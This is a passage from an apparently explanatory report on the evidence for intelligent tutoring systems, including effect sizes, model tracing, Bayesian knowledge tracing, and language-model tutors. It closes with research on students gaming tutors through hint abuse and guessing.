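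Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect size of 0.40 across 18 evaluations in school mathematics. They offer several reasons why this is higher than the result of Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's earlier review. That review included programs such as Plato Algebra that mark only final answers, and some of its studies compared groups that already differed widely before the teaching began, in one case by 1.09 SD. It also relied more on standardised tests. Kulik and Fletcher's average for school mathematics was 0.72 on local tests and 0.10 on standardised ones, and the second figure is close to the earlier review's result.

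The choice of test can't explain the whole difference. On tests that teachers or researchers had designed for the course, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper still found only 0.10 to 0.13 SD, far below 0.72. Another reason is that Kulik and Fletcher excluded trials that went badly. In one evaluation of a geometry tutor, an experienced teacher's classes gained 0.96 SD, while those of two teachers new to the software scored 0.23 SD below the comparison group. Kulik and Fletcher used 0.96 for this study in their main analysis, though elsewhere they give 0.35 for the study as a whole.

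Leaving out bad trials makes sense if the aim is to find out what the software can do when people use it properly. A school deciding whether to buy it also needs to know how often things go wrong, so the lower average, which includes the bad trials, is more useful to the school.

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper also found that programmes shorter than a school year had an average effect of 0.26 SD, while those lasting a year or more averaged −0.01 SD. The novelty may have worn off, but the longer trials also tended to be larger, use standardised tests and run without much help from researchers, which could also explain the difference. Studies in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.30 SD, while those published elsewhere averaged −0.01 SD.

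### Large trials in schools

Individual trials of the Cognitive Tutor give a better idea than any average of what happened when schools adopted it. Kulik and Fletcher list seven that used only standardised tests:

| Where and when | Students | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, Oklahoma, 2000–01 | 257 | 0.40 |
| Miami, 2000–01 | 777 | 0.22 |
| Seven states, second year of the trial | 9,840 | 0.20 |
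| Maui, Hawaii, 2005–06 | 345 | 0.03 |
| Eleven schools in four districts, 2004–06 | 775 | about −0.1 |
| Virginia Beach, 1999–2000 | 445 | −0.07 |
| Baltimore County (geometry), 2005–08 | 699 | −0.19 |

The Miami evaluation is the one mentioned earlier, in which the lead shrank to 0.02 SD on the statewide test.

The seven-state trial, by John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, is by far the largest. They matched middle and high schools in pairs and randomly chose one school in each pair to adopt Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, while the other kept its existing algebra course. The schools used the software much as they would have if they had bought it. Nearly 10,000 students took part in the first year and another 10,000 in the second. Kulik and Fletcher report an effect of −0.06 SD in the first year, which was not reliably different from zero, and a reliable effect of 0.20 SD in the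 second.

The second-year effect was a gain over schools that also taught algebra all year, on a test that neither the software's developers nor the teachers had written. The obvious explanation for the improvement is that teachers had learned to use the course, but the trial can't prove this because it randomly assigned schools to the software, not to experienced or inexperienced teachers. Only the second-year result appears in Kulik and Fletcher's main average.

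ASSISTments, a free website for mathematics homework, requires much less of a school. Students do the problems their teacher sets and get immediate feedback and hints, and the teacher gets a report on who struggled with what. An early one-week experiment with 28 fifth graders found an advantage of 0.61 SD over paper homework, according to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper. Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues later ran a randomised trial with 2,850 seventh graders in 43 schools in Maine, where the state gave every seventh grader a laptop. Teachers in the ASSISTments schools also received training. At the end of the year, their students were 0.18 SD ahead on a standardised test.

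Researchers at WestEd, an American education research organisation, repeated the trial in 63 schools in North Carolina, where the pandemic interrupted the second year. In eighth grade, a year after using the website, the students had a lead of about 0.10 SD on the state test. This is a sixth of the effect in the first small experiment, but a gain that lasts a year is worth having from a free homework tool. The package also included reports and training for teachers, so neither trial isolates the effect of the feedback to students.

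The evidence on weaker students is mixed. They gained the most in Maine, but Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found negative average effects for low achievers and suggested that these students may lack the prior knowledge or self-discipline to work with the software. That finding rests on only three studies, however, and much of it comes from one with an effect of −0.48 SD even after adjustment for students' starting points. This is too little evidence to conclude that tutoring software harms students who are behind.

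### What to expect from a tutoring system

A well-run intelligent tutoring system (ITS) can reasonably be expected to raise scores by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations (SD) over ordinary teaching on a test of the material it taught. On a standardised mathematics test after a year in ordinary schools, the expected gain is between zero and 0.2 SD. A good human tutor would probably do as well as an ITS or slightly better. VanLehn's estimate of 0.76 SD for ITS is optimistic even for favourable conditions.

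These gains took a substantial amount of class time. Students on Cognitive Tutor courses generally spent two lessons a week at the computer and three with their teacher, according to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper. In the trial with eleven schools, students used the software for 2,149 minutes over 24 weeks, or about 90 minutes a week, but did no better than their peers, so regular use doesn't guarantee a gain. Because the software replaced lessons, though, a gain of 0.2 SD means students learned more in the same time. This is a harder test than the one for Guru, which was used in extra sessions.

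Teachers made a large difference too. The experienced teacher in the geometry study walked round the room while students worked, helping those who were stuck and giving the others harder questions. The two newcomers treated the software as their replacement and used the time to mark papers. Kulik and Fletcher found four studies that had both stronger and weaker trials of the same system. The median effect was 0.44 SD in the stronger trials and −0.01 SD in the weaker ones.

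Some of the weaker results had technical causes. In a one-hour session with a programming tutor in Hamburg, students on the first day waited up to a minute for a response and gained nothing. The next day, after the fault was repaired, the effect was 0.31 SD. Andes, a physics tutor, had an effect of 0.21 on exams in its first year at the US Naval Academy, when it had many bugs and few exercises for students. Its effect averaged 0.57 in later years.

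It is less clear how much practice students need to achieve these gains. In 39 of the 107 comparisons that Ma and colleagues collected, the researchers didn't report how long the tutoring lasted. Even a record of hours would not show how much of that time students spent working out the steps themselves.

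## Step feedback and mastery requirements, in tutoring systems and in chatbots

Most of the credit for tutoring systems' results goes to feedback on each step and the requirement to master a topic before moving on. The case for feedback comes partly from research on human tutors. In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, VanLehn sums up about 20 studies of why human tutors succeed and finds strong evidence for only two explanations: hints that advance the student's reasoning and feedback that catches errors quickly. The evidence for detailed diagnosis, sophisticated teaching strategies and selecting tasks for each student was weak. The case for mastery requirements rests largely on Bloom's experiments, where they accounted for about half of the two-sigma gain.

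### How model tracing checks a step

The Cognitive Tutor checks students' work by a method called model tracing. The software contains many rules, each describing one step a student might take in a given situation. Most are correct algebra, but some deliberately reproduce common mistakes. When a student enters a step, the software applies the rules that fit the current state of the problem and looks for one whose result matches that step.

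In the balloon problem, the student has reached 5280 = 8500 − 250X. The rules that fit might include these:

| Rule | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the constant from both sides | 5280 − 8500 = −250X | Accept |
| Add the X term to both sides | 5280 + 250X = 8500 | Accept |
| Faulty: combine the constant with the number in front of X | 5280 = 8250X | Reject, with a message about unlike terms |
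| Faulty: move the constant without changing its sign | 5280 + 8500 = −250X | Reject, with a message about signs |

If a student's entry matches no rule, the tutor turns it red without a message, because the software can't distinguish a typing slip from a misconception that nobody wrote a rule for. Even when an entry matches a rule for a known error, the diagnosis is only a good guess. Designers also have to anticipate unusual but correct steps, or the tutor will reject them.

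The software uses the same rules to generate hints by working out a correct next step from wherever the student is in the problem. The rules also identify the skill each step required, which the software needs for knowledge tracing.

Checking each step makes an error much easier to find. If nothing had stopped the student at 5280 = 8250X, she would have divided and answered 0.64 minutes. Software that marks only final answers would reject 0.64 and leave her to search the whole solution, from the conversion of the mile to the last division. With step feedback, the mistake must be in the one step she has taken since the last accepted line. VanLehn makes the same argument about hints, that a small one is often enough to get a student to the next step but rarely enough to get her through the rest of a long problem.

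### The interaction plateau

In the evidence VanLehn collected, learning rises from no tutoring to feedback on answers, rises again with feedback on steps, and then levels off, with step-based software at 0.76 SD and human tutors at 0.79. He calls this the interaction plateau. It contradicts what he describes as a widely held belief that students learn even more when a human tutor or a substep-based program asks about the reasoning within a step. In 11 direct comparisons, dialogue within steps beat simpler step-based tutoring by an average of 0.16 SD, but none of the differences was statistically reliable.

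The most careful evidence comes from seven physics experiments by VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, described in *Interaction plateau*, a reference page from LearnLab, a Pittsburgh research centre. Students wrote short essays on questions such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun. When an essay missed a step in the argument or got one wrong, some students discussed the step with a human tutor by typed message and others with one of two dialogue programs. A fourth group read an explanation instead, adapted from one program's dialogue into a monologue. In the first two experiments, all four groups scored about 1.0 SD higher than students who had only read a textbook, with no reliable difference among the four.

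Other studies found similar results, but they were small. Three comparisons in Andes, the physics tutor, tested dialogue against a 300-word text with 26, 21 and 12 students, and none favoured the dialogue. In a study of physics homework with 15 per group, students gained 1.31 SD more with human tutors than with ordinary homework, and 1.01 SD more with a step-based program. The difference between the tutors and the program wasn't statistically reliable, but with groups this small only a very large difference would have been. The evidence rules out a large benefit from finer interaction, but not a modest one.

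In *What does the Interaction Plateau imply for Lifelong Learning Companions?*, VanLehn offers two reasons for the plateau. First, designers make each step small enough for a student to manage, so simple help will do when she gets stuck. Second, a student who has just got a step wrong has a reason to read the explanation carefully. He concludes that the content of the help matters, not its form.

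In one exception from the physics experiments, human tutors did better than written explanations. The students had never taken college physics but used materials written for students who had, and the tutors apparently helped by putting the explanations in simpler terms. LearnLab also says the plateau applies only to tasks with several steps and to groups that learn the same content.

A later experiment of VanLehn's suggests that well-timed questions may help a lot, even though more conversation doesn't seem to help by itself. His team used machine learning to decide when a physics tutoring program should ask the student for a step and when it should supply the step itself. Students gained 0.84 SD more under this policy than an earlier group whose software had chosen at random.

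This matters for chatbots because their main strength is fluent conversation. For a student who already enters her steps and has them checked, conversation will probably add little to a good written explanation. It should be more useful when the explanation is too advanced for her, or when the subject has no rules for checking steps.

### Finding errors with a language model

If a student shows her steps, a chatbot can comment on mistakes that no designer foresaw. But it has no list of correct and faulty rules to check the steps against, so its feedback may be wrong.

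The best models are now good at finding errors in tidy written work. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the first mistake in 200 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them faulty. It picked the exact step in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and came within one step in 94. It found no mistake in 97 of the 100 correct solutions. But the solutions came from other language models, not students, and Opus had a correct solution to compare them with. A student's chatbot would have to work out the solution itself, though current models can solve school algebra easily.

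Useful feedback also has to tell the student something she can act on. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) took recorded tutoring conversations and had four commercial models write the tutor's next reply. An automatic grader gave the replies these scores:

| Model | Noticed the mistake | Located it | Gave guidance | Gave a usable next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5% | 72.5% | 85.5% | 46.5% |
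| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98% | 75.5% | 90% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 78% | 90% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 77.5% | 90.5% | 54% |

None of these models is its company's strongest. A reply that doesn't locate the mistake may also be good teaching, since a tutor may want the student to find it. The low scores in the last column are harder to excuse, because a student who learns that she is wrong but not what to try next is still stuck. A tutoring system's hints always end with something the student can do.

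Models can also help too much. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) found that GPT-5, acting as a tutor, often revealed the full solution and the final answer, whereas a bottom-out hint in an intelligent tutoring system gives away only one step.

Results from prepared test cases may not carry over to a classroom. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) gave 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 a voice tutor for Scratch, a programming language in which children assemble visual blocks. The tutor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed not to reveal solutions, and it received the pupil's speech and a live view of the screen. One of the researchers had first tested it on 24 projects with typical errors planted in them. In that pilot, it failed to address an error in 15.7% of the replies where one existed. With the pupils, the figure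 was 61.5% of 603 replies.

The researcher had worked in a quiet room with a studio microphone and begun each conversation by describing what was going wrong. The pupils spoke briefly and mostly just answered the tutor's questions. Nine of the 23 believed its answers were always correct, although they had all watched a video explaining that it could make mistakes. Newer models would probably miss fewer errors, but they would still depend on children to explain what they were trying to do. A tutoring system avoids this by making children enter each step in a set place.

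### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Each step a tutoring system accepts or rejects is also evidence of what the student knows. Corbett and his colleague John Anderson published the standard way of using this evidence, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994. It assumes that a student has either learned a rule or not, and it uses four probabilities:

- **prior:** she knew the rule before her first attempt
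- **learning:** she learns it in the course of an attempt
- **guess:** she gets the step right without knowing the rule
- **slip:** she gets the step wrong despite knowing it

Let K be the current estimate that she knows the rule, which starts at the prior. The software first revises K in the light of her answer:

after a correct answer, revised K = K × (1 − slip) ÷ [K × (1 − slip) + (1 − K) × guess]

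after a wrong answer, revised K = K × slip ÷ [K × slip + (1 − K) × (1 − guess)]

It then allows for the chance that she has just learned the rule:

new K = revised K + (1 − revised K) × learning

Take a prior of 0.3, learning of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1, and imagine 100 students attempting their first step. Thirty know the rule, and 27 of them get the step right. Of the 70 who don't know it, 14 guess correctly. That makes 41 correct answers, 27 of them from students who know the rule, so a student who answers correctly has a probability of 27 ÷ 41, or 0.66, of knowing it. Allowing for learning adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.69. Two more correct answers have this effect:

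| Correct answer | K before | After the evidence | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The usual threshold for mastery is 0.95, so three correct answers in a row are enough. If she had got the third step wrong, the estimate would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.63, and she would have needed two more correct answers to pass. If the guess rate were 0.5, as on true-or-false questions, she would need six correct answers in a row.

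The only student data the calculation uses is whether each answer was right. Three correct answers copied from a classmate or a chatbot therefore raise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.69, 0.92 and then 0.98, just as three correct answers the student worked out alone would. The guess rate allows for luck, but a copied answer is nearly always right whether or not the student knows the rule, so it is no evidence of knowledge and should leave the estimate at 0.3.

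Cognitive Tutors normally count a request for a hint as an error, so getting an answer from the tutor's hints lowers the estimate of what the student knows, while copying a correct answer from a phone raises it. Students have also copied answers into ALEKS, another mathematics program with a mastery requirement. Copied answers can lead such programs to move students on to harder work they aren't ready for.

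### Choosing problems and tracking knowledge with a chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot has no mastery requirement to fool. Here is how it compares with the Cognitive Tutor:

| | Cognitive Tutor | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next problem? | The software, to practise skills the student lacks | The student or her teacher |
| Does the student show her steps? | Yes, to make progress | Only if she decides to |
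| Is there a lasting estimate of her knowledge? | Yes, a probability for each rule | Not by default |
| Must she get something right unaided? | Yes, until every estimate passes the threshold, though it can't detect outside help | No |

A chatbot responds so well to what a student has just written that it is easy to overlook its lack of a lasting estimate of what the student knows. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) points out that a language-model tutor without extra components can't track which concepts a learner has repeatedly struggled with. Some chatbots store notes about a user between conversations, but a note that a student finds algebra hard is much less useful for choosing a problem than a separate probability, for each rule, that the student knows it.

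A chatbot could in principle work out what a student knows from her past answers. *OmniEdu* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called LongTutor. According to *RegulaTutor* (2026), the benchmark contains 1,000 cases, each with 199 entries from a learner's history, and models must classify the learner's state of knowledge into one of four categories. The best model, which Liang and colleagues built and trained partly on LongTutor material, scored 54%. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored lower.

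Claude Opus 5 scored much higher, at 84%, on the part of the benchmark that tests use of evidence from the history. It can find the facts but seems to have trouble drawing a conclusion about the student from them.

Choosing the next task is easier if someone else supplies the structure of the course. In *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, Steiner and Hochweber (2026) gave six models lists of tasks on linear functions and told them which ones a student had mastered. The models had to name every task the student was ready for and no others. For example, a student who can find a line's slope on a graph but not its intercept isn't ready to write its equation.

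| What the models received | Complete set of tasks correct |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, with an instruction to work out the prerequisites | 62.8% |
| Descriptions and the actual prerequisites | 96.3% |
| Descriptions and every permissible combination of mastered tasks | 98.2% |

With descriptions alone, about a fifth of the tasks the models recommended were unsuitable. Some of these choices may have been defensible, since another course might teach the topics in a different order. The jump to 96.3% shows that current models follow a course's structure well when they have it. But Steiner and Hochweber acknowledge that a simple program with the same prerequisites would make no mistakes. The test also gave every model a correct list of what the student had mastered, which a chatbot doesn't normally have.

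The result also shows that current models can use information about a learner, at least in a structured task, so an older, more pessimistic finding now looks dated. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 situations from an algebra tutor and removed pieces of information, such as the student's errors or the skills involved, before asking models for advice. The advice from GPT-4o and the smaller of two Llama 3 models did not reliably change, whichever piece was missing. The larger Llama model responded only to the student's errors.

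Few studies have tested whether language-model tutors improve learning by adapting their teaching to a model of what the learner knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of language-model tutoring. Only 20 included an explicit model of the learner's knowledge, and 14 of those used it to decide what the tutor did next. Only nine studies had a tutor whose teaching policy acted on such a model and also measured the effect on a learner or task outcome.

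### Adding adaptive problem selection to a chatbot tutor

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested what adaptive problem selection adds to a chatbot tutor. From January to June 2025, students from ten Taipei high schools took a Python course with lectures and practice problems on one platform. All students could use the same chatbot, which had instructions not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. They had to solve each problem before moving on to the next. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student either to a fixed sequence of problems, which went from easy to hard within each module, or to software that chose the difficulty of each problem.

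The software estimated each student's starting level, the highest level she could reach and how fast she was learning. It updated these estimates partly from a language model's count of her serious attempts and its rating of her conversations with the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of difficulty levels and set her next problem at the first level of the sequence with the best predicted result. The software did not use Bayesian knowledge tracing, because beginners rarely write a working program on the first try. Many fail because of a small syntax error, and a record of right and wrong first attempts would have suggested that they never learned anything.

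The students took a written final exam in person, without digital devices. The adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 enrolled students. It left out those who had dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some whose version of the programme wasn't comparable. Losses did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Most of the gain came from beginners, who scored 0.215 SD higher with adaptive problems. Students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). The gain was also larger in less selective schools (0.173 SD) than in more selective ones (0.039 SD). A fixed sequence may suit students who can already handle its harder problems but leave beginners struggling.

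Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, reasoning that students in high-performing countries gain about 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. Chung conceded that this was "not a perfect estimate", according to the Star-Telegram. The conversion is misleading here because the exam was a narrow test of the course the students had just taken.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. Its students also asked the chatbot for more explanations and fewer answers, and their conversations got higher ratings. In a statistical analysis, the extra time or the extra attempts could account for almost all of the gain. But the trial didn't assign students to spend more time, so this explanation is less certain than the gain itself.

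The trial is good evidence for adaptive problem selection, but it can't show how much the chatbot or the requirement to solve every problem contributed, because both groups had them. The students were also unusually willing. They had all volunteered, as The Hechinger Report notes, and were working towards a certificate they could use in college applications.

Even the comparison group had more structure than a student using a general-purpose chatbot on her own. Its problems came in a sensible order, its tutor held back answers, and every program had to pass automatic tests. The platform also disabled copy and paste, but a student could still type in a program from another screen, and it would have passed the tests.

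## How students game tutoring systems and what it costs them

A student can get through a tutoring system without learning by asking for hints or guessing until she has every answer, one step at a time, from the tutor itself. In *Gaming the System*, Ryan Baker traces the first report of this behavior to 1973, when computers taught by teletype. A high-school student later called it "sleazing". Baker, who was beginning to study it at Carnegie Mellon University, held a contest to find a term that researchers could put in print, and "gaming the system" won.

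### Hint sequences and the assistance dilemma

Sale and Muldner, in *Learning with an algebra computer tutor*, reproduce two real hint sequences, which run roughly like this:

| Request | Geometry version of the Cognitive Tutor | Andes (physics) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enter the radius of circle A | Check your trigonometry |
| Second | How can you get the radius from the diameter? | A general formula for the component of a vector along an axis |
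| Third | The radius is half the diameter | Replace cos(20°) with sin(20°) |
| Fourth | The radius is 46.5 | |

The last hint in each column is the bottom-out hint. The early hints can be almost useless to a student who is stuck. For example, the first geometry hint only repeats the task.

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) reports that earlier tutors gave students the answer on demand, and that designers introduced several levels of help partly because students asked for answers too often. But students who get too little help stay stuck, while those who get too much lose the practice the exercise was meant to give them. Researchers who work on Cognitive Tutors call this the assistance dilemma, and they have no general rule for how much help to give. A hint sequence leaves the decision to the student, so it works only if she reads each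 hint and stops asking once she has enough to go on.

### Clicking through and guessing

*Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) describes two main ways of gaming a tutor. The first is hint abuse, or clicking quickly through the hints to the answer. In a geometry tutor, for example, four clicks reveal the answer 46.5, which a student can type in without knowing what a radius is. The second is systematic guessing, such as ticking every box in a multiple-choice question until the tutor accepts one.

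Neither is quite cheating, because the student breaks no rule and uses only the hints and feedback the designers provided. Some students find other loopholes, such as choosing material they have already memorised.

Baker and colleagues found that a patient student can game the tutor and finish a section without learning the material, despite the mastery requirement. Hint requests and wrong guesses keep the tutor's estimate of a skill low, but the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers move slow students on to keep them with the class.

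### The 2004 classroom study

In a 2000 paper, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger asked whether students know when they need help. Baker acknowledges that they had already linked hint abuse to poorer learning. The 2004 study also covered guessing, and compared gaming with other ways students waste class time.

The study covered five classes in two suburban American schools, with students aged about 12 to 14. Seventy students completed every stage. They watched a presentation on scatterplots, took a test, used a Cognitive Tutor on the subject for two lessons, and took a second test. While they worked, two of the researchers observed one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed beforehand. They watched from the corner of their eye so that the student wouldn't notice. This gave 563 observations, about eight per student.

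Students were working, or talking about the work, in 82% of the observations. They were chatting about something else in 11%, gaming the tutoring system in 3%, inactive in 3%, and doing something else alone, such as reading a magazine, in 1%. The observers saw 24% of the students gaming the system at least once.

The tutor did its job on the whole, with average scores rising from 40% to 71%. Baker and colleagues then calculated how strongly each behaviour went with scores on the second test. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship:

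| Measure | Correlation with second test |
|---|---|
| Gaming | −0.38 |
| General achievement in mathematics course | 0.36 |
| Score on first test | 0.32 |
| Talking about the work | −0.24 |
| Chatting about something else | −0.19 |
| Inactivity | −0.08 |
| Other solitary off-task behaviour | −0.08 |

Students spent very little of the lesson gaming the system, but gaming predicted their final scores about as well as their prior knowledge did. Students who gamed more tended to score lower, and the correlation was still −0.34 after adjusting for the first test and general achievement.

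The students who gamed the system also talked more about the work, which makes the negative figure for such talk less surprising. They may have been getting answers from their neighbours or the teacher, or the teacher may have noticed them gaming and come over.

To see how much learning students might lose by gaming, the researchers picked out the eight who gamed at the highest rates. All eight had scored 17% or less on the first test, so the fair comparison is with students who scored equally low on it and whom the observers never saw gaming.

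| Group | Students | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest gamers | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, similarly low start | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Everyone never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

Eight students are too few to establish that the gap of 24 percentage points is real, though a gap that large would matter a great deal. The p-value was 0.10, so if the two groups did not really differ, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true gap could plausibly range from 53 points against the gamers to 5 points in their favour. The correlation of −0.38 is more reliable because it uses all 70 students, but its plausible range is still wide, from about −0.16 to −0.56.

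The label "heaviest gamers" is also unreliable. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17, and 17 students gamed at least once, so the observers probably caught most of them only once. A student caught once in eight observations had a rate of 12.5% and fell into the heavy group, while one caught once in ten did not. Such crude measurement usually hides a relationship more than it creates one, so it doesn't account for the correlation. The study can therefore support the claim that students who game learn less, but it can't show how much less.

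### How many students game

Across several tutoring systems, Baker, Walonoski and colleagues estimated that 10 to 40% of students game at least some of the time. Other researchers measure gaming as a share of students' work, which gives quite different numbers. In the 2004 classes, for example, 24% of students gamed the system, but gaming made up only 3% of observations. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* that gaming made up around 3 to 10% of students' work in many past studies. The share was typically 20 to 40% in tutors that, like the one they studied, lead students through a problem in fixed steps with hints.

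Gaming also predicts how students do later. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* cites studies linking it to lower state test scores (Pardos and colleagues, 2014) and to college enrolment (Adjei and colleagues, 2021). Zhang and colleagues also link it to lower grades and a smaller chance of choosing a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Students who game tend to be behind already, and whatever put them behind may also affect where they end up, so these links don't establish that gaming causes the later outcomes. Gaming is more useful as a warning sign, which schools can find in the software's records years in advance.

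### Why students game

Boredom does not explain gaming well in the 2004 data. Bored students should also chat and stare out of the window, but the eight heaviest gamers did such things in 15% of observations, against 14% for students who never gamed. Baker and colleagues suggested that gamers might care more about finishing problems than about learning from them, or that they might avoid the hardest steps because early failures had convinced them they were no good at the subject.

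Baker and colleagues found no reliable link between gaming and a preference for looking good over learning. Their paper *Why Students Engage* brought together three questionnaire studies, with 102, 108 and 323 students, and compared the answers with software estimates of how often each student gamed. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, by Baker, Roll and colleagues, reports the first of these studies in more detail. It found that students who preferred looking good over learning worked more slowly and made fewer errors. Anxiety about using the tutor had no link with gaming either.

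The answers that did correlate with gaming suggest that students who game find the work hard and unpleasant. Those who gamed more were more likely to call the problems frustratingly difficult (a correlation of 0.23), less likely to think they were good at mathematics (−0.26) and less likely to say they finish what they start (−0.26). Of 18 teachers who used the homework site ASSISTments with their classes, 12 had already listed frustration among their top three explanations for gaming, and 11 had listed a lack of drive. But these correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in gaming between students.

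According to LearnLab's *Baker Choices in LE Space*, differences between lessons predict gaming better than differences between students. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which lesson features such as badly designed toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. The 56% is probably too high, because the researchers checked 79 lesson features for a link with gaming, and a search that wide will turn up some matches by luck. It is still plausible that the lesson matters more than the student, because even a willing student who can't understand a hint has a reason to click for the next one.

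### What students think about while gaming

Some students think hard while gaming a tutoring system, even though gaming looks like disengagement. Zhang and colleagues had ten university students talk aloud while solving chemistry problems in an intelligent tutoring system called StoichTutor. The problems involved converting units, such as moles to atoms. The researchers divided the software's records into 117 stretches of eight actions each and judged that 39 involved gaming.

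Students spoke more during gaming, averaging 105 words per stretch compared with 74 in other stretches. They more often took in information from the question, hints or feedback (in 46% of gaming stretches and 24% of the others) and noticed errors (26% and 19%), but they less often made a plan (21% and 27%). One student read out a hint about where to put the molecular weight and then said, "I'll just put 3204 here."

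The researchers interpret gaming as a bad form of self-regulated learning, the process by which students set goals, plan, act and check their own work. In their view, a student who games the tutor still manages her work, but she reacts to whatever the tutor shows her instead of planning ahead.

This evidence is weak, though. Reading a hint aloud counts as taking in information and also adds to the word count, so part of the result arises because students who abuse hints have hints on the screen. The difference in planning is about 8 stretches out of 39 against 21 out of 78, which is too small to support a conclusion, even though the published analysis reports it as highly reliable. The ten participants were also paid volunteers with a researcher beside them. Baker reports that students in a laboratory stop gaming when told to, whereas in a classroom they typically start again as soon as the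 teacher walks away.

### Does gaming weaken students, or do weak students game?

Weak students game tutoring systems more. In the 2004 study, gaming had a correlation of −0.27 with scores on a test given before students used the tutor. It is harder to tell whether gaming then puts them further behind.

Slow learners would get stuck more often, game more as a result, and finish with lower scores even if gaming did no harm. The comparison with 24 students who started equally low is meant to address this, but a test on which everyone scores about 7% can't distinguish quick learners from slow ones. Adjusting for general achievement partly addresses the problem, and it hardly changed the correlation, which is some evidence that gaming does harm learning.

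A second study of the same scatterplot lesson, with 102 students, appears to support this finding, though less strongly than a fresh replication would. Baker, Roll and colleagues replaced the observers with a program that used each student's clicks to estimate how often the student gamed. The program distinguished harmful gaming, which had a correlation of −0.33 with scores on the second test after adjustment for the first, from harmless gaming, which had no reliable relationship with learning. The evidence is weaker because, according to the 2008 paper, the researchers had developed the program partly from students' test scores, which in effect trained it to classify gaming as harmful when the student did badly.

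In *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning*, Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker (2009) found that gaming tends to reduce what a student learns from the current step, while off-task behaviour tends to reduce the number of steps she practises. This makes sense because a student who chats for five minutes in the middle of a problem loses that time but can still work out the equation when she comes back. If she clicks through to the answer, the step is finished and she has lost the chance to work it out.

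Even this doesn't settle the matter, because students tend to game on the steps they find hardest, where they might have learned little anyway. The most convincing test is to stop students from gaming and see whether they learn more, which some of the interventions in the next section attempt. For now, it seems most likely that struggling students turn to gaming and, as a result, get less practice on the steps they can't yet do.

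### Learning from the answer

However, students can sometimes learn from looking up the answer. They can learn a good deal from worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out, if they explain to themselves why each step follows. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argued in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* that a bottom-out hint can serve the same purpose. A student who clicks straight to it may be looking for an example to study.

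The software can't record what she is thinking, so they estimated how long she thought about the hint. She may do this before typing the answer or after it, when the clock for the next step is already running. The estimate adds the two together:

thinking time = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on such a step)

Suppose a student enters the answer 7 seconds after seeing the hint, and typing takes her 1 second. She then spends 9 seconds before her first entry on the next step, where she would normally spend 6. Her thinking time is the 6 seconds she didn't spend typing plus the 3 extra seconds on the next step, or 9 seconds in total. Someone who copies the answer and moves on would have a thinking time close to zero. Shih and colleagues used each student's median times so that a long break would not distort the result.

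They applied this to records from the geometry tutor. Among 18 students using the ordinary version, thinking time correlated with learning gains at 0.48. Among 19 who also had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, the correlation was 0.41. Total time with the tutor correlated with gains at only 0.23 in the first group. With 18 students, the true correlation for thinking time could be close to zero or above 0.7, and careful students may both think longer and learn more for other reasons. Still, the finding weakens the case for treating every quick run to the last hint as abuse. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* likewise notes that some behaviour that software had flagged as gaming turned out to be harmless, or even good for learning.

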